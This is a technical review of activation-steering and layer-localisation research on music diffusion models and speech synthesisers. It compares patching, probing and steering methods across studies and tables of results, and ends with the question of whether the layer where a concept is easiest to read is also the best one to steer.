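Staniszewski and colleagues selected the layers with an average impact of at least 0.10.

| Model | Selected layers | Relative depth | Average impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ace-Step | 7 and 8 of 24 | 29% and 33% | 0.29 and 0.49 |
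| Stable Audio Open | 12, 13 and 14 of 24 | 50%, 54% and 58% | 0.22, 0.51 and 0.12 |
| AudioLDM2 | 45, 46 and 51 of 64 | 70%, 72% and 80% | 0.33, 0.15 and 0.36 |

In each model, the impacts of the two or three selected layers add up to 0.78–0.85, which would be about four fifths of the prompt's effect if the layers acted independently. The true share could be higher or lower, because swapping one layer at a time can't detect effects that require two layers together.

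For AudioLDM2, the paper gives the range as layers 45–51, but only layers 45, 46 and 51 qualify at its threshold. Layers 49 and 50 qualify at 0.075, but 47 and 48 don't qualify even at 0.05, so the range has a gap and is less compact than in the two transformers. In Stable Audio Open, lowering the threshold to 0.05 adds layers 5, 6 and 19 (at 21%, 25% and 79% of the model's depth), so some of the prompt's influence lies far from the middle. The selection for Ace-Step is the most stable, staying the same for thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20.

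It also takes few prompts to find the two Ace-Step layers. Random subsets of 34 pairs per concept gave the same two layers in practically all of 200 draws, although only about two thirds of the subsets agreed with the full set on which of the two ranked first. The number of clips required is

N = C × (L + 2) × P × S

for C concepts, L layers, P prompt pairs and S noise samples. The two extra runs are the ones with no layer patched and with all of them patched. For ten concepts in Ace-Step this gives 10 × 26 × 34 × 8 = 70,720 clips, or about 33 hours on one graphics processor.

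### What depth means in a U-Net

In a transformer, every layer works on a sequence of the same length. A U-Net's encoder makes the representation coarser in stages, so that each position covers a longer stretch of sound, and its decoder restores the detail. Skip connections carry the output of each encoder stage directly to the decoder stage with the same resolution.

A layer's number gives its place in the order of computation but not the level of detail it works at. In a symmetrical U-Net, a layer at 70% of the depth works at the same resolution as one at 30%, and the coarsest layers are in the middle. The selected layers of AudioLDM2 are in the decoder, where the network is already restoring detail. They come late in the order of computation, but they may still work on a fairly coarse version of the sound.

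The number of layers also depends on what is counted as a layer. *Melodia* (2025), which edits music by changing attention in AudioLDM2, counts 16 layers in the same U-Net. If each of these corresponds to four consecutive layers in the count of 64, layers 45–51 fall within the twelfth and thirteenth of the 16.

### Steering two layers instead of 24

If layers 7 and 8 of Ace-Step control the concepts, steering should work best there. Staniszewski and colleagues tested this with difference-in-means, which they call contrastive activation addition. They added opposite phrases, such as "fast song" and "slow song", to 50 short descriptions, such as "a jazz piece". At each layer, they averaged the cross-attention block's output over time, subtracted the average for one set of prompts from the average for the other, and scaled the result to length one. They computed a separate vector for each of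 the 30 denoising steps. During generation, they added a multiple of the step's vector to the block's output, which then enters the residual stream.

Their main score balances two measurements. The first, Δa, is how much closer the sound comes to the concept, according to MuQ. The second, p, is the perceptual distance between the steered and the unsteered clip. Plotting Δa against p for different steering coefficients gives a curve, and the score is the area under it up to a common limit P:

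score = ∫ Δa dp, from 0 to P

The limit is based on how far a clip changes when the prompt includes the concept throughout generation. If Δa rises linearly and reaches g at the limit, the score is gP/2, so doubling the gain at the same distance doubles the score. Comparing methods at equal distance avoids a problem in the MusicGen experiments, where steering more layers also made the steering stronger.

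The benchmark covers nine concepts, steered in both directions on 100 new prompts.

| Method | What it changes | All layers | Layers 7 and 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | activations | 0.075 | 0.104 |
| AUSteer | selected numbers in the activations | 0.081 | 0.096 |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations | – | 0.118 |
| Concept Sliders | weights | 0.086 | 0.068 |
| FreeSliders | the model's final prediction at each step | 0.079 | 0.080 |
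| Prompt switching | the prompt, partway through denoising | 0.084 | 0.068 |
| Text embeddings | the encoded prompt | 0.014 | 0.023 |
| Token embeddings | one token of the encoded prompt | 0.035 | 0.032 |

Restricting difference-in-means to the two layers raises its average score by 39%. The averages are weak evidence on their own, with standard errors of 0.016 and 0.019, but the two-layer version scored higher for all nine concepts, which would be very unlikely by chance. With CLAP in place of MuQ, it scored higher for eight of the nine. It also did better in all nine tests that combined two or three concepts, such as piano, violin and jazz.

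The sparse autoencoder scored highest. Staniszewski and colleagues trained one on each of the two layers and picked features with a formula that text search engines use to find distinctive words:

score of a feature = m × log(1 + 1/n)

Here m is the feature's average activation for prompts with the concept, and n is its average for the opposite prompts. A small constant added to n prevents division by zero. A feature that averages 2 with piano and 0.1 without it scores 4.8, while one that averages 3 in both cases scores 0.9. The steering vector is the sum of the directions of the highest-scoring features.

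They chose the number of features separately for each concept, from 5 to 500 per layer, using 20 other prompts. Plain difference-in-means has no such setting, so tuning may explain part of the sparse autoencoder's advantage. It also has no all-layer version for comparison, so its score isn't evidence that using two layers is better than using all 24.

### Why sliders need all the layers

Concept Sliders train small corrections to the attention weights of every layer, and moving the slider scales all the corrections together. They work worse when restricted to layers 7 and 8, probably because training adjusts the corrections jointly. If a concept needs a total change of 24 units and training spreads it evenly over 24 layers, these two layers contribute only two units. Making their corrections twelve times larger to make up the difference could push the layers far outside their normal range.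 A difference-in-means vector is computed separately for each layer, so the vectors for layers 7 and 8 are complete without the other 22.

Switching the prompt at only two layers also lowers the score, to 81% of its original value. This is close to the two layers' combined impact of 0.78, which would make sense if the remaining layers contribute about a fifth of the prompt's effect. But the two figures measure different things, so the match may be a coincidence.

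### Steering everything except the selected layers

The opposite test leaves the selected layers alone and steers all the others. Staniszewski and colleagues ran it on all three models with four concepts (piano, fast tempo, happy mood and female vocals). The scores are averages over the four concepts and are best compared within a row, since the scale may differ between models.

| Model | All layers | Selected layers | All other layers |
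|---|---|---|---|
| Ace-Step | 0.055 | 0.083 | 0.021 |
| Stable Audio Open | 0.310 | 0.334 | 0.158 |
| AudioLDM2 | 0.149 | 0.406 | 0.031 |

In Ace-Step and AudioLDM2, steering the other layers achieves little on average. In Stable Audio Open, it achieves almost half as much as steering the selected layers, and for piano, steering all layers works slightly better than steering only the selected ones.

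The Ace-Step average also combines very different results for different concepts. Steering towards piano fails completely without layers 7 and 8, scoring −0.008 compared with 0.141 at those two layers. For tempo, the other 22 layers score 0.059, about half as much as layers 7 and 8. For mood, the other layers score 0.036 and the two layers 0.049, and with CLAP the scores are nearly equal, at 0.044 and 0.046. The paper's term for the selected layers, "semantic bottleneck", therefore fits piano much better than mood.

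The scores depend on MuQ and CLAP, the same two models that helped select the layers. As a check, Staniszewski and colleagues compared the scores with measurements of the sound itself in clips steered with the sparse autoencoder. The MuQ score for tempo correlated at 0.98 with the rate of sound onsets, and its score for the singer's gender correlated at 0.83 with a voice classifier. These correlations use averages over all clips at each coefficient. Any two quantities that rise steadily with the coefficient would correlate strongly, so the check confirms the trend but is weaker evidence about individual clips.

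### Where AUSteer and patching disagree

AUSteer is a steering method that selects layers automatically, without patching. For each number in the activations, it counts how often the number is higher with the concept than without it, over all prompt pairs and time frames:

β = ± max(share of cases where it is higher, share where it is lower)

The sign of β gives the more common direction. The method keeps the numbers with the largest |β| across the whole network, so layers with few consistent numbers receive little or no steering. In Ace-Step, the method often selected different layers than patching did.

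| Concept | Share of selected numbers in layers 7 and 8 | Layer with the most | Score, all layers | Score, layers 7 and 8 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piano | 2% | 22 (92%) | 0.049 | 0.102 |
| Mood | 12% | 14 (58%) | 0.026 | 0.053 |
| Violin | 16% | 22 (92%) | 0.032 | 0.104 |
| Rap or singing | 20% | 8 (33%) | 0.069 | 0.072 |
| Tempo | 48% | 8 (33%) | 0.092 | 0.080 |
| Singer's gender | 55% | 8 (33%) | 0.019 | 0.031 |
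| Jazz or rock | 62% | 8 (33%) | 0.187 | 0.185 |
| Acoustic or electric guitar | 64% | 8 (33%) | 0.099 | 0.077 |
| Classical or electronic | 73% | 8 (33%) | 0.156 | 0.159 |

For piano, mood and violin, AUSteer mostly selected from layers other than 7 and 8, and restricting it to those two layers at least doubled the score. For concepts where about half or more of its selection was already in these layers, the restriction usually made little difference or lowered the score. Staniszewski and colleagues conclude that AUSteer finds the layers where a concept is most reliably encoded, which are not necessarily the layers where changing it has the most effect.

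Two features of the formula may explain this. It doesn't include the size of a difference, so a number that is 0.01 higher in 90% of cases ranks above one that is 5 higher in 80% of them. It also doesn't separate cause from effect. By layer 22 the sound already contains a piano, and because the queries come from the sound, the layer's output will differ consistently even if the layer did not help add the piano.

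### The listening study

In an online test, listeners rated clips steered for piano, the singer's gender or tempo. They could use a slider to switch among seven steering strengths while each clip played. They then rated from 1 to 5 how well the music took on the concept without sounding unnatural or losing its identity, and separately rated the sound quality and the smoothness of the transition. The study collected 1,279 rated samples in 32 sessions, but only seven listeners finished all 15 rounds.

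The table gives the average ratings on the first question for methods restricted to layers 7 and 8, split by how the listeners rated their own musical skill. The study did not include Concept Sliders.

| Method | Skill 1–2 | Skill 3–5 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 3.23 | 3.40 |
| AUSteer | 3.10 | 3.42 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 3.27 | 3.17 |
| FreeSliders | 3.38 | 2.71 |
| Prompt switching | 3.20 | 2.80 |
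| Text embeddings | 2.69 | 2.32 |
| Token embeddings | 2.64 | 2.58 |

The more skilled group clearly preferred the three methods that steer activations, while the less skilled group rated FreeSliders highest. Neither group rated the sparse autoencoder highest, although it scored best on the automatic benchmark. The groups are small, with 18 and 14 sessions, and one professional musician supplied 105 of the 782 ratings in the second group. The ratings compare methods at the same two layers, so they can't show whether listeners hear a benefit from leaving the other layers unchanged.

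### Where a prompt takes effect and where a concept is represented

Staniszewski and colleagues studied only cross-attention, because the text enters these networks only there. They left self-attention, the feed-forward parts and the residual stream for later work. Their patching results therefore show the depth at which the prompt takes effect, but the model may represent the concept at other depths.

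Suppose layer 8 of Ace-Step adds "piano" to the residual stream and the next 16 layers turn it into the sound of a piano. Giving layer 15 a prompt about a violin would then change little, because that layer already receives "piano" from the stream. Layer 15's impact would be close to zero even though it represents the concept and helps produce the sound. Steering the residual stream there could still work.

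This also limits the comparison with MusicGen and language models, where most experimenters steered the residual stream. Language models have no cross-attention and receive the prompt at their first layer, so the Ace-Step result has no direct counterpart in them.

### The contrast with image generators

Surprisingly, voices, instruments, tempo, mood and genre all depend on the same layers. According to Staniszewski and colleagues, studies of image generators found that different concepts depend on different layers. Those studies also located concepts by patching or by changing the prompt at single layers, so the difference between patching and probing does not fully explain why the music and image results differ.

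Part of the contrast may come from the choice of concepts. An image prompt can describe the style of the whole picture or an object in one corner, but nearly all the music concepts in this study describe the whole clip, and none describes pitch or harmony. In MusicGen and similar models, Kanatas and colleagues found that the layers where tonal properties are most readable are deeper than those for genre or emotion, so a patching study that included keys and chords might find a second group of layers.

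### Later studies of audio diffusion

*Probing-Based Test-Time Steering of Music Diffusion Transformers*, which also studies Stable Audio Open, provides the strongest contrary evidence. It uses the weights of linear probes for instruments, vocals and genre as steering vectors, and finds that steering is strongest at early layers rather than at layers 12–14. The two results are compatible if vectors added early stay in the residual stream and more layers act on them, while the prompt affects the output mainly through the middle layers. The success measure may also favour the method, because probes both supply the vectors and detect the concept. Evaluation with a separate audio-language model confirmed that steering can suppress a concept, but showed that it adds one only in some settings.

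A study of a newer version of ACE-Step also points to early layers. In *Ghost in the Encoder*, Vohra, Kyirong and colleagues (2026) gave ACE-Step 1.5 the lyrics of 2,000 songs by 100 artists, without naming the artists or describing the music. They then trained linear probes to identify the artist from activations at ten of the layers. For the keys and values, accuracy averaged 0.292, compared with 0.01 by guessing. For the activations that represent the sound, accuracy rose sharply in the first two layers and was generally lower from layers 12–13 onwards, ending at 0.10–0.14. If the new version also has 24 layers, numbered from zero, layers 12–13 are at 54–58% of the depth.

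Vohra and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they can't tell whether the later layers discard the information or turn it into acoustic detail that a linear probe misses. Some of the information reaches the music, since a probe identified the artist from the finished audio with an accuracy of 0.109. The experiment also concerns lyrics, which enter the model through a separate encoder, and the layers that respond to lyrics may not be the ones that respond to a description such as "sad jazz".

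*AnchorSteer* (Chang, Ho and colleagues, 2026) avoids selecting layers by hand. It generates clips from a specific prompt, such as "A solo piano music piece", then trains a small module for each steered layer so that the model can reconstruct these clips from noise when the prompt is only "A music piece". The modules have to supply what the shorter prompt leaves out. They are trained together, like the corrections in Concept Sliders, so their success doesn't show which layers matter most. Used alone, the modules often changed the rhythm along with the instrument, so *AnchorSteer* adds a second system that preserves the melody and rhythm.

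Pitch may be steerable without changing any layer. *Pitch-class Steering for Diffusion-based Music Generation via Latent-space Probes* (2026) trains a probe to read pitch classes (notes regardless of octave) from the compressed sound that Stable Audio Open denoises. During generation, it uses the probe's error as a loss to guide the music towards chosen notes. This made melodies more coherent and didn't require retraining the model. The autoencoder produces the compressed representation before the diffusion network processes it, so at least some pitch information is accessible outside the network's 24 layers.

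## Where does emotion sit in speech synthesis models?

In the speech synthesiser CosyVoice2, the emotion in a voice depends mainly on the first of its two networks, the speech language model. The best single layers for steering emotion are layers 14 and 17 of 24 (58% and 71% of the depth). In a similar system, IndexTTS2, they are layers 6 and 8 of 24 (25% and 33%). Steering the second network, the flow-matching model, also changes the emotion, but it alters the speaker's voice more than steering the first does.

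### What each stage receives

Both stages receive the reference recording, so either could be the source of the emotion in the finished speech.

*CosyVoice 2* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that divides the work between a language model and a flow-matching model. The language model imitates the accent, emotion and prosody (the melody and rhythm of speech) of a reference recording. The flow-matching model adds the timbre of the voice, using the recording's spectrogram and a speaker embedding, a vector that identifies the voice. The language model does not receive this embedding because the embedding also contained information about language and manner of speaking, which made the prosody less natural.

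The language model has 24 layers and produces 25 tokens per second of speech. The flow-matching model has 56 layers and processes the spectrogram in ten denoising steps. Papers on steering treat it as a plain stack of transformer layers, but Du, Wang and colleagues describe it as a U-Net, so a layer's relative depth may not indicate how detailed its representation is.

### Swapping the emotional reference

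Wang and colleagues, who developed the steering method CoCoEmo, tested the two stages of CosyVoice2 separately. They gave an emotional reference to the language model and a neutral one to the flow-matching model, then did the reverse. For each sentence and speaker, they generated angry, sad, happy, surprised and neutral versions and compared the pitch and energy contours of every pair with the concordance correlation coefficient:

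CCC = 2 r σₓ σᵧ / (σₓ² + σᵧ² + (μₓ − μᵧ)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each contour. Unlike r, the CCC falls when one contour is higher overall. If two pitch contours have the same shape and a standard deviation of 20 hertz, but one is 40 hertz higher, r is 1 and the CCC is 0.33. A lower CCC therefore means the emotions sound more different.

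| Stage with the emotional reference | CCC for pitch | CCC for energy | Variation in speaking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0.109 | 0.308 | 0.691 |
| Flow-matching model | 0.305 | 0.737 | 0.518 |

Pitch, energy and speaking rate all differ more between emotions when the language model has the emotional reference. The difference in speaking rate is probably the least reliable. The flow-matching model turns every token into two spectrogram frames, so it has little influence on the length of the speech, yet the rate varied by 0.518 even when only the flow-matching model's reference changed. Much of this variation may come from random differences between runs of the language model. Comparing five neutral versions would show how much of the variation in pitch and energy is also random.

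The test also leaves out voice quality, such as harshness or breathiness, which can express emotion and which the flow-matching model is well suited to adding. The result is therefore good evidence about prosody in CosyVoice2, but not about every aspect of an emotional voice.

### Probes and steering in the language model

To find the layers, Wang and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise the five emotions at ten points inside each layer, including the inputs and outputs of attention. They used the activation at the last token of recordings by actors, with different speakers in the training and test data. Accuracy was highest at layers 10–17 of 24 in CosyVoice2 (42–71%) and layers 5–10 of 24 in IndexTTS2 (21–42%). Within a layer, accuracy was highest at the output of attention.

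Wang and colleagues call these layers "mid-to-late", which fits CosyVoice2 but not IndexTTS2. The difference may come from how emotion enters the model. *IndexTTS2* (2025) describes adding an emotion embedding to the speaker information at the start of the input sequence, so emotion is available from the first layer. CosyVoice2 has to extract emotion from the speech tokens of the reference recording.

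Wang and colleagues then steered each layer separately. They computed difference-in-means vectors between emotional and neutral speech, matching the speaker and, where possible, the sentence. They measured success with emotion2vec, a model that estimates the probability of each emotion in a recording. They picked out layers 17 and 14 in CosyVoice2 and layers 6 and 8 in IndexTTS2 based on this steering test, not the probes. Across the layers of CosyVoice2, the correlation between probe accuracy and steering success was 0.51.

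They also tested combinations of layers, adding layers in order of how well each steered on its own. For each combination, they looked for the highest steering coefficient that raised a speech recogniser's word error rate by no more than 0.5 percentage points.

| Model | Layers steered | Highest coefficient | Probability of the target emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2 | 17 | 5.5 | 0.219 |
| CosyVoice2 | 17, 14 | 4.5 | 0.251 |
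| CosyVoice2 | 17, 14, 18 | 4.0 | 0.249 |
| IndexTTS2 | 6 | 7.0 | 0.129 |
| IndexTTS2 | 6, 8 | 6.5 | 0.251 |
| IndexTTS2 | 6, 8, 1 | 6.0 | 0.483 |
| IndexTTS2 | 6, 8, 1, 7, 2 | 4.0 | 0.527 |

Steering a third layer brings no gain in CosyVoice2 but nearly doubles the probability in IndexTTS2, where the third layer is layer 1, only 4% of the way through the network. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues describe the early layers of IndexTTS2 as easy to read but relatively ineffective to steer. They suggest that the emotion embedding at the input outweighs a vector added to the latest token. The three-layer result shows that an early layer can still contribute a lot when other layers are steered too.

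### How strongly the emotion changes

Wang and colleagues steered layers 14 and 17 of CosyVoice2 and layers 1, 6 and 8 of IndexTTS2 in their main tests. They compared steering with each system's built-in control, a written instruction in CosyVoice2 and a set of emotion weights in IndexTTS2. The table gives the average probability of the target emotion. The acted recordings come from the same collections as the vectors, while the dialogues come from a separate collection, IEMOCAP.

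| Model and test material | No control | Built-in control | Coefficient 3 | Coefficient 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice2, acted recordings | 0.023 | 0.278 | 0.134 | 0.366 |
| IndexTTS2, acted recordings | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.254 | 0.433 |
| CosyVoice2, dialogues | 0.334 | 0.575 | 0.455 | 0.590 |
| IndexTTS2, dialogues | 0.328 | 0.639 | 0.465 | 0.614 |

Strong steering clearly beats the built-in controls on the acted recordings but is about equal to them on the dialogues. In CosyVoice2, steering has a larger advantage when the words suggest a different emotion from the one requested. In the dialogues with the greatest mismatch, the probability was 0.197 without control, 0.436 with an instruction and 0.504 with steering.

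Steering barely changed how similar the voice was to the reference speaker's. In CosyVoice2, the word error rate for acted recordings rose from 4.31% to 5.33% at the higher coefficient. Listeners rated only how natural the speech sounded, so the evidence that the emotion changed comes from emotion2vec.

### Steering the flow-matching model instead

In *EmoSteer-TTS*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2025) steered the flow-matching transformers in F5-TTS, E2-TTS and CosyVoice2. The first two systems have no speech language model, so their flow-matching transformers must produce both prosody and timbre.

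Their method selects what they call emotion-relevant tokens. These are time positions in the activations, not text or codec tokens. The method has four steps:

1. Generate speech from neutral and emotional references and record the residual stream at the chosen layers.
2. Stretch the activations to a common length and subtract the neutral average from the emotional one. This gives a difference vector uᵢ for each time position i.
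3. Add one uᵢ at a time to every position while generating speech from a neutral reference, and use emotion2vec to estimate the probability pᵢ of the target emotion.
4. Keep the 200 positions with the highest probabilities and combine their vectors into one steering vector s.

The formula for the last step is

s = Σ wᵢ uᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(pᵢ) / Σ exp(pⱼ)

The weights vary little. A position with a probability of 0.9 counts only 1.65 times as much as one with 0.4, so s is close to a plain average of the selected vectors. Most of the benefit of the search must therefore come from leaving out the other positions.

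In F5-TTS, steering raised the average similarity to emotional recordings from 0.055 to 0.275, while the word error rate rose from 2.14% to 2.79%. The similarity scores might overstate the effect because emotion2vec, the model used to compute them, also helped choose the positions. However, a second speech model, SenseVoice, gave nearly the same result. In CosyVoice2, steering gave a similarity of 0.275, compared with 0.255 for a written instruction.

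### Layer tests in F5-TTS

Xie and colleagues did not use probes to choose layers. They steered every fifth layer in F5-TTS and CosyVoice2 and every third layer in E2-TTS, beginning with layer 1. In F5-TTS, which has 22 layers, they compared this choice with steering blocks of consecutive layers:

| Layers steered | Relative depth | Effect on emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 5–32% | moderate |
| 8–14 | 36–64% | slightly stronger |
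| 15–22 | 68–100% | weaker |
| 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21 | 5–95% | strongest for all six emotions |

Steering the middle block works best of the three, but only slightly better than the early block. The five spaced layers work better than any block even though each block has more layers, so the number of steered layers can't explain the difference. Without tests of single layers, it is unclear whether a few of the five are responsible or whether emotion control benefits from steering layers across the whole network.

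Xie and colleagues suggest that the last block is weaker because deep layers deal with acoustic detail. Another possible reason is that their published code adds the vector only at the positions of the reference recording, so attention has to transfer the change to the new speech. When the vector is added late, fewer attention layers remain to do this.

Steering during the first third of the denoising steps had little effect, steering during the middle and final thirds had more, and steering at every step worked best.

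### Do the two accounts conflict?

The reference swap shows that CosyVoice2 normally forms emotional prosody in its language model, but a steering vector in the next stage, the flow-matching model, can still change the sound. Results from F5-TTS and E2-TTS can't contradict the CosyVoice2 finding, because those systems have no language model to compare.

Wang and colleagues also reproduced EmoSteer-TTS in CosyVoice2 and compared it with their own method. The task was to mix emotions in proportions that matched the judgements of several human raters. If two of three raters heard happiness in a recording and one heard sadness, the target was two thirds happiness and one third sadness. The rank correlation below measures whether the emotions increased in the intended order.

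| Test material | Stage steered | Coefficient | Probability of target emotions | Rank correlation | Speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted recordings | none | – | 0.065 | – | 0.871 |
| Acted recordings | language model | 5.0 | 0.149 | 0.209 | 0.870 |
| Acted recordings | flow matching | 1.5 | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.836 |
| Acted recordings | flow matching | 2.0 | 0.160 | 0.193 | 0.807 |
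| Acted recordings | both | 1.5 | 0.198 | 0.178 | 0.832 |
| Dialogues | none | – | 0.197 | – | 0.888 |
| Dialogues | language model | 5.0 | 0.253 | 0.215 | 0.890 |
| Dialogues | flow matching | 1.5 | 0.257 | 0.216 | 0.869 |
| Dialogues | flow matching | 2.0 | 0.272 | 0.117 | 0.844 |
| Dialogues | both | 1.5 | 0.266 | 0.246 | 0.869 |

Steering either stage can make the speech about equally emotional. The clearest advantage of steering the language model is that it preserves the speaker's voice. Steering both stages together makes the emotion stronger, but the word error rate for the dialogues reached 20.93% at a coefficient of 2.5.

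In *A Geometric Perspective on Composable Emotion Steering in Text-to-Speech Models*, Wang, Bailey and Dang (2026) offer an explanation for the change in voice. They trained linear probes for emotion at every layer of both stages of CosyVoice2 and tested them on new recordings of both familiar and unfamiliar speakers.

| | Language model | Flow-matching model |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy, familiar speakers | 0.80 | 0.89 |
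| Best accuracy, unfamiliar speakers | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Layers with the highest accuracy | 10–17 of 24 (42–71%) | no clear peak among 56 |

Emotion is easier to read in the flow-matching model as long as the probe was trained on the same speaker. The probe's accuracy drops sharply for new speakers, so the activations for anger or joy must depend heavily on whose voice it is. A vector averaged over many speakers is therefore likely to change the voice along with the emotion. This dependence on the speaker fits the design of CosyVoice2, where only the flow-matching model receives the speaker embedding.

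### How emotion directions combine

Both methods mix emotions by adding their steering vectors in the desired proportions:

v = Σ p(e) v(e)

Mixing the vectors this way preserves the proportions only if they point in sufficiently different directions. Suppose the vectors for happiness and sadness have length one and the target is two thirds happiness and one third sadness. If they are perpendicular, the mixture pushes the activation by 0.67 along the happiness vector and 0.33 along the sadness vector. If their cosine similarity is 0.8, the pushes are 0.93 and 0.87, which are nearly equal instead of two to one.

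Wang, Bailey and Dang used intrinsic dimension to investigate whether the emotions have separate directions. For each recording, they measured the distances r₁ to r₅₀ to its 50 nearest neighbours and estimated the dimension as

d = 1 / average of log(r₅₀ / rᵢ)

An average of 0.1, for example, means ten dimensions. They calculated d for each emotion separately and for all emotions together. In the language model, pooling the emotions raised the dimension by 0.84 on average, and the increase appeared from layer 6 onwards (25%). In the flow-matching model, pooling lowered it by 1.48. They conclude that emotions add their own directions in the language model but share most of their directions in the flow-matching model.

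The increase is small compared with the roughly 28 dimensions of the language model's activations. The measure is also indirect. If each emotion formed a completely separate cluster, a recording's nearest neighbours would all share its emotion, and pooling would barely change the estimate. Cosine similarities between the emotion vectors would test the idea more directly.

The steering results only partly support this. Wang, Bailey and Dang report that steering the language model consistently controls proportions better than steering the flow-matching stage, but their comparison leaves out flow-matching steering at a coefficient of 1.5, where the two stages tie on the dialogues. Control is also imprecise in both stages. The dominant emotion increased most in 72.4% of the acted clips with language-model steering and in 65.9% with flow-matching steering at a coefficient of 0.5, although the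 rank correlation for the latter was practically zero.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence for separate directions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the language model of IndexTTS2 and selected the six features most specific to each emotion. The sets for anger, happiness and sadness did not overlap. One feature was enough to steer towards happiness, while steering towards anger and sadness worked better with several.

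### Other layers of the speech language model

Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) probed a newer system, CosyVoice3, in *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*. Their probes distinguished emotional from neutral speech almost perfectly, starting at layer 4 of 24 (17% depth). However, the emotional and neutral clips came from different collections, so the probes may have detected recording conditions instead of emotion. Probes limited to one sparse autoencoder feature did best at layers 12–16 (50–67% depth), close to the range for CosyVoice2.

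| Source | Model | Layers | Relative depth | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | CosyVoice2, language model | 10–17 of 24 | 42–71% | probe |
| Wang and colleagues | CosyVoice2, language model | 14 and 17 of 24 | 58% and 71% | steering each layer |
| Wang and colleagues | IndexTTS2, language model | 5–10 of 24 | 21–42% | probe |
| Wang and colleagues | IndexTTS2, language model | 6 and 8 of 24 | 25% and 33% | steering each layer |
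| Koriagin and colleagues | CosyVoice3, language model | 12–16 of 24 | 50–67% | probe on one feature |
| Wang, Bailey and Dang | CosyVoice2, flow matching | no peak among 56 | – | probe |
| Xie and colleagues | F5-TTS, flow matching | 8–14 of 22 | 36–64% | steering blocks of layers |

Steering can also work far outside these ranges. Du, Shi and colleagues steered IndexTTS2 at layer 16 (67%), much deeper than its best layers in the CoCoEmo experiments. Twenty listeners rated the accuracy of the emotion at 3.22 out of 5, compared with 3.10 for a difference-in-means vector and 1.82 for six random features. Koriagin and colleagues steered CosyVoice3 at layer 20 (83%) and raised the probability of laughter from 0.015 to 0.791. Neither experiment compared layers, so these depths work but may not be the best.

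Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *EmoShift*, steered the original CosyVoice at the output of its language model, after the last layer. An emotion recogniser then identified the intended emotion in 74.3% of clips, up from 69.7%. EmoShift trains a separate matrix for each emotion to compute the steering vector from the current activation, so an ordinary difference-in-means vector might not work there. Steering here can still affect the rest of the sentence, because each speech token the model selects becomes part of the input for the next one.

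## Is the layer where a concept is easiest to read also the best one to steer?

The layer where a concept is easiest to read is often not the best one to steer. Early evidence came from research on editing facts in language models, where researchers had used causal tracing to find the layers that hold a fact and then edited those layers. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the tracing results are almost no help in choosing which layer to edit.

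Causal tracing is a form of activation patching. The experimenter gives a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" and adds noise to the input vectors for the landmark's name. In one example, the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. The experimenter then restores the original activations around one layer, which recovers part of the lost probability. The tracing effect is the fraction recovered, so a restored probability of 0.462 would give an effect of 0.5.

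Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They used ROME, a method that changes the weights of a single layer's MLP, to replace each fact with a false one at each of nine layers. At layer 6 (21% of the depth), ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts with a larger tracing effect there, with a correlation of −0.13. Across all nine layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

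This is partly a ceiling effect, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or reinforcing it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained much less, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override what other layers have added to the residual stream, so a fact can be changed at layers that don't store it.

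### From editing to steering

Editing changes a model's weights, while steering changes its activations, so the result doesn't necessarily carry over to steering. Some researchers continued to choose steering layers by how readable the concept was in each layer. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024), for example, ranks layers by probe accuracy and steers the highest-ranked ones.

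*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) directly compared the best layers for probing and steering in three models that process text, images and sound. The best layer for probing was anywhere from 29% to 100% of the way through the network, but the best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74%. The paper attributes the steering peak to the same two requirements as the window explanation. A formula based on them predicted the best steering layer exactly in one model and missed by one layer in another. However, its two parameters were fitted separately to each model, which makes it easy to match a single number.

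In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) steered Gemma-2-2B towards particular one-word answers, such as "November" in lists of months. The table shows how much steering raised the probability of the target word under each rule for choosing the layer.

| Task | Best of all layers | Best logit lens | Next-to-last layer | Best trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
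| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, yet the layer where it was most accurate was almost useless for steering sequences. That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because only 10 of the 433 sequence prompts had the answer "November". If the probe had to pick these out, always answering "not November" would have scored 97.7%. The logit lens, which tests whether a layer's activation already predicts the right word, identified the best layer to steer in all three tasks, but always steering at the next-to-last layer worked nearly as well.

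The best layers in these tasks were 22–24, counted from 0 to 25 (88–96% of the depth), far later than for most behaviours. Steering at layer 13 (54%) had almost no effect. Success here meant changing the next word, and a vector that points to a word can do this without further processing by later layers. A change in personality or mood, by contrast, has to last for many words. The best layer for steering therefore depends on what the experimenter counts as success.

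### Mode and key in Aria

The most detailed comparison in music comes from *Harmonic Representations in Symbolic Music Transformers are Localized and Controllable*. Silberschein, Wei and Rott Shaham studied Aria, a transformer that predicts written notes instead of sound. They number its layers from 0 to 15, so it appears to have 16.

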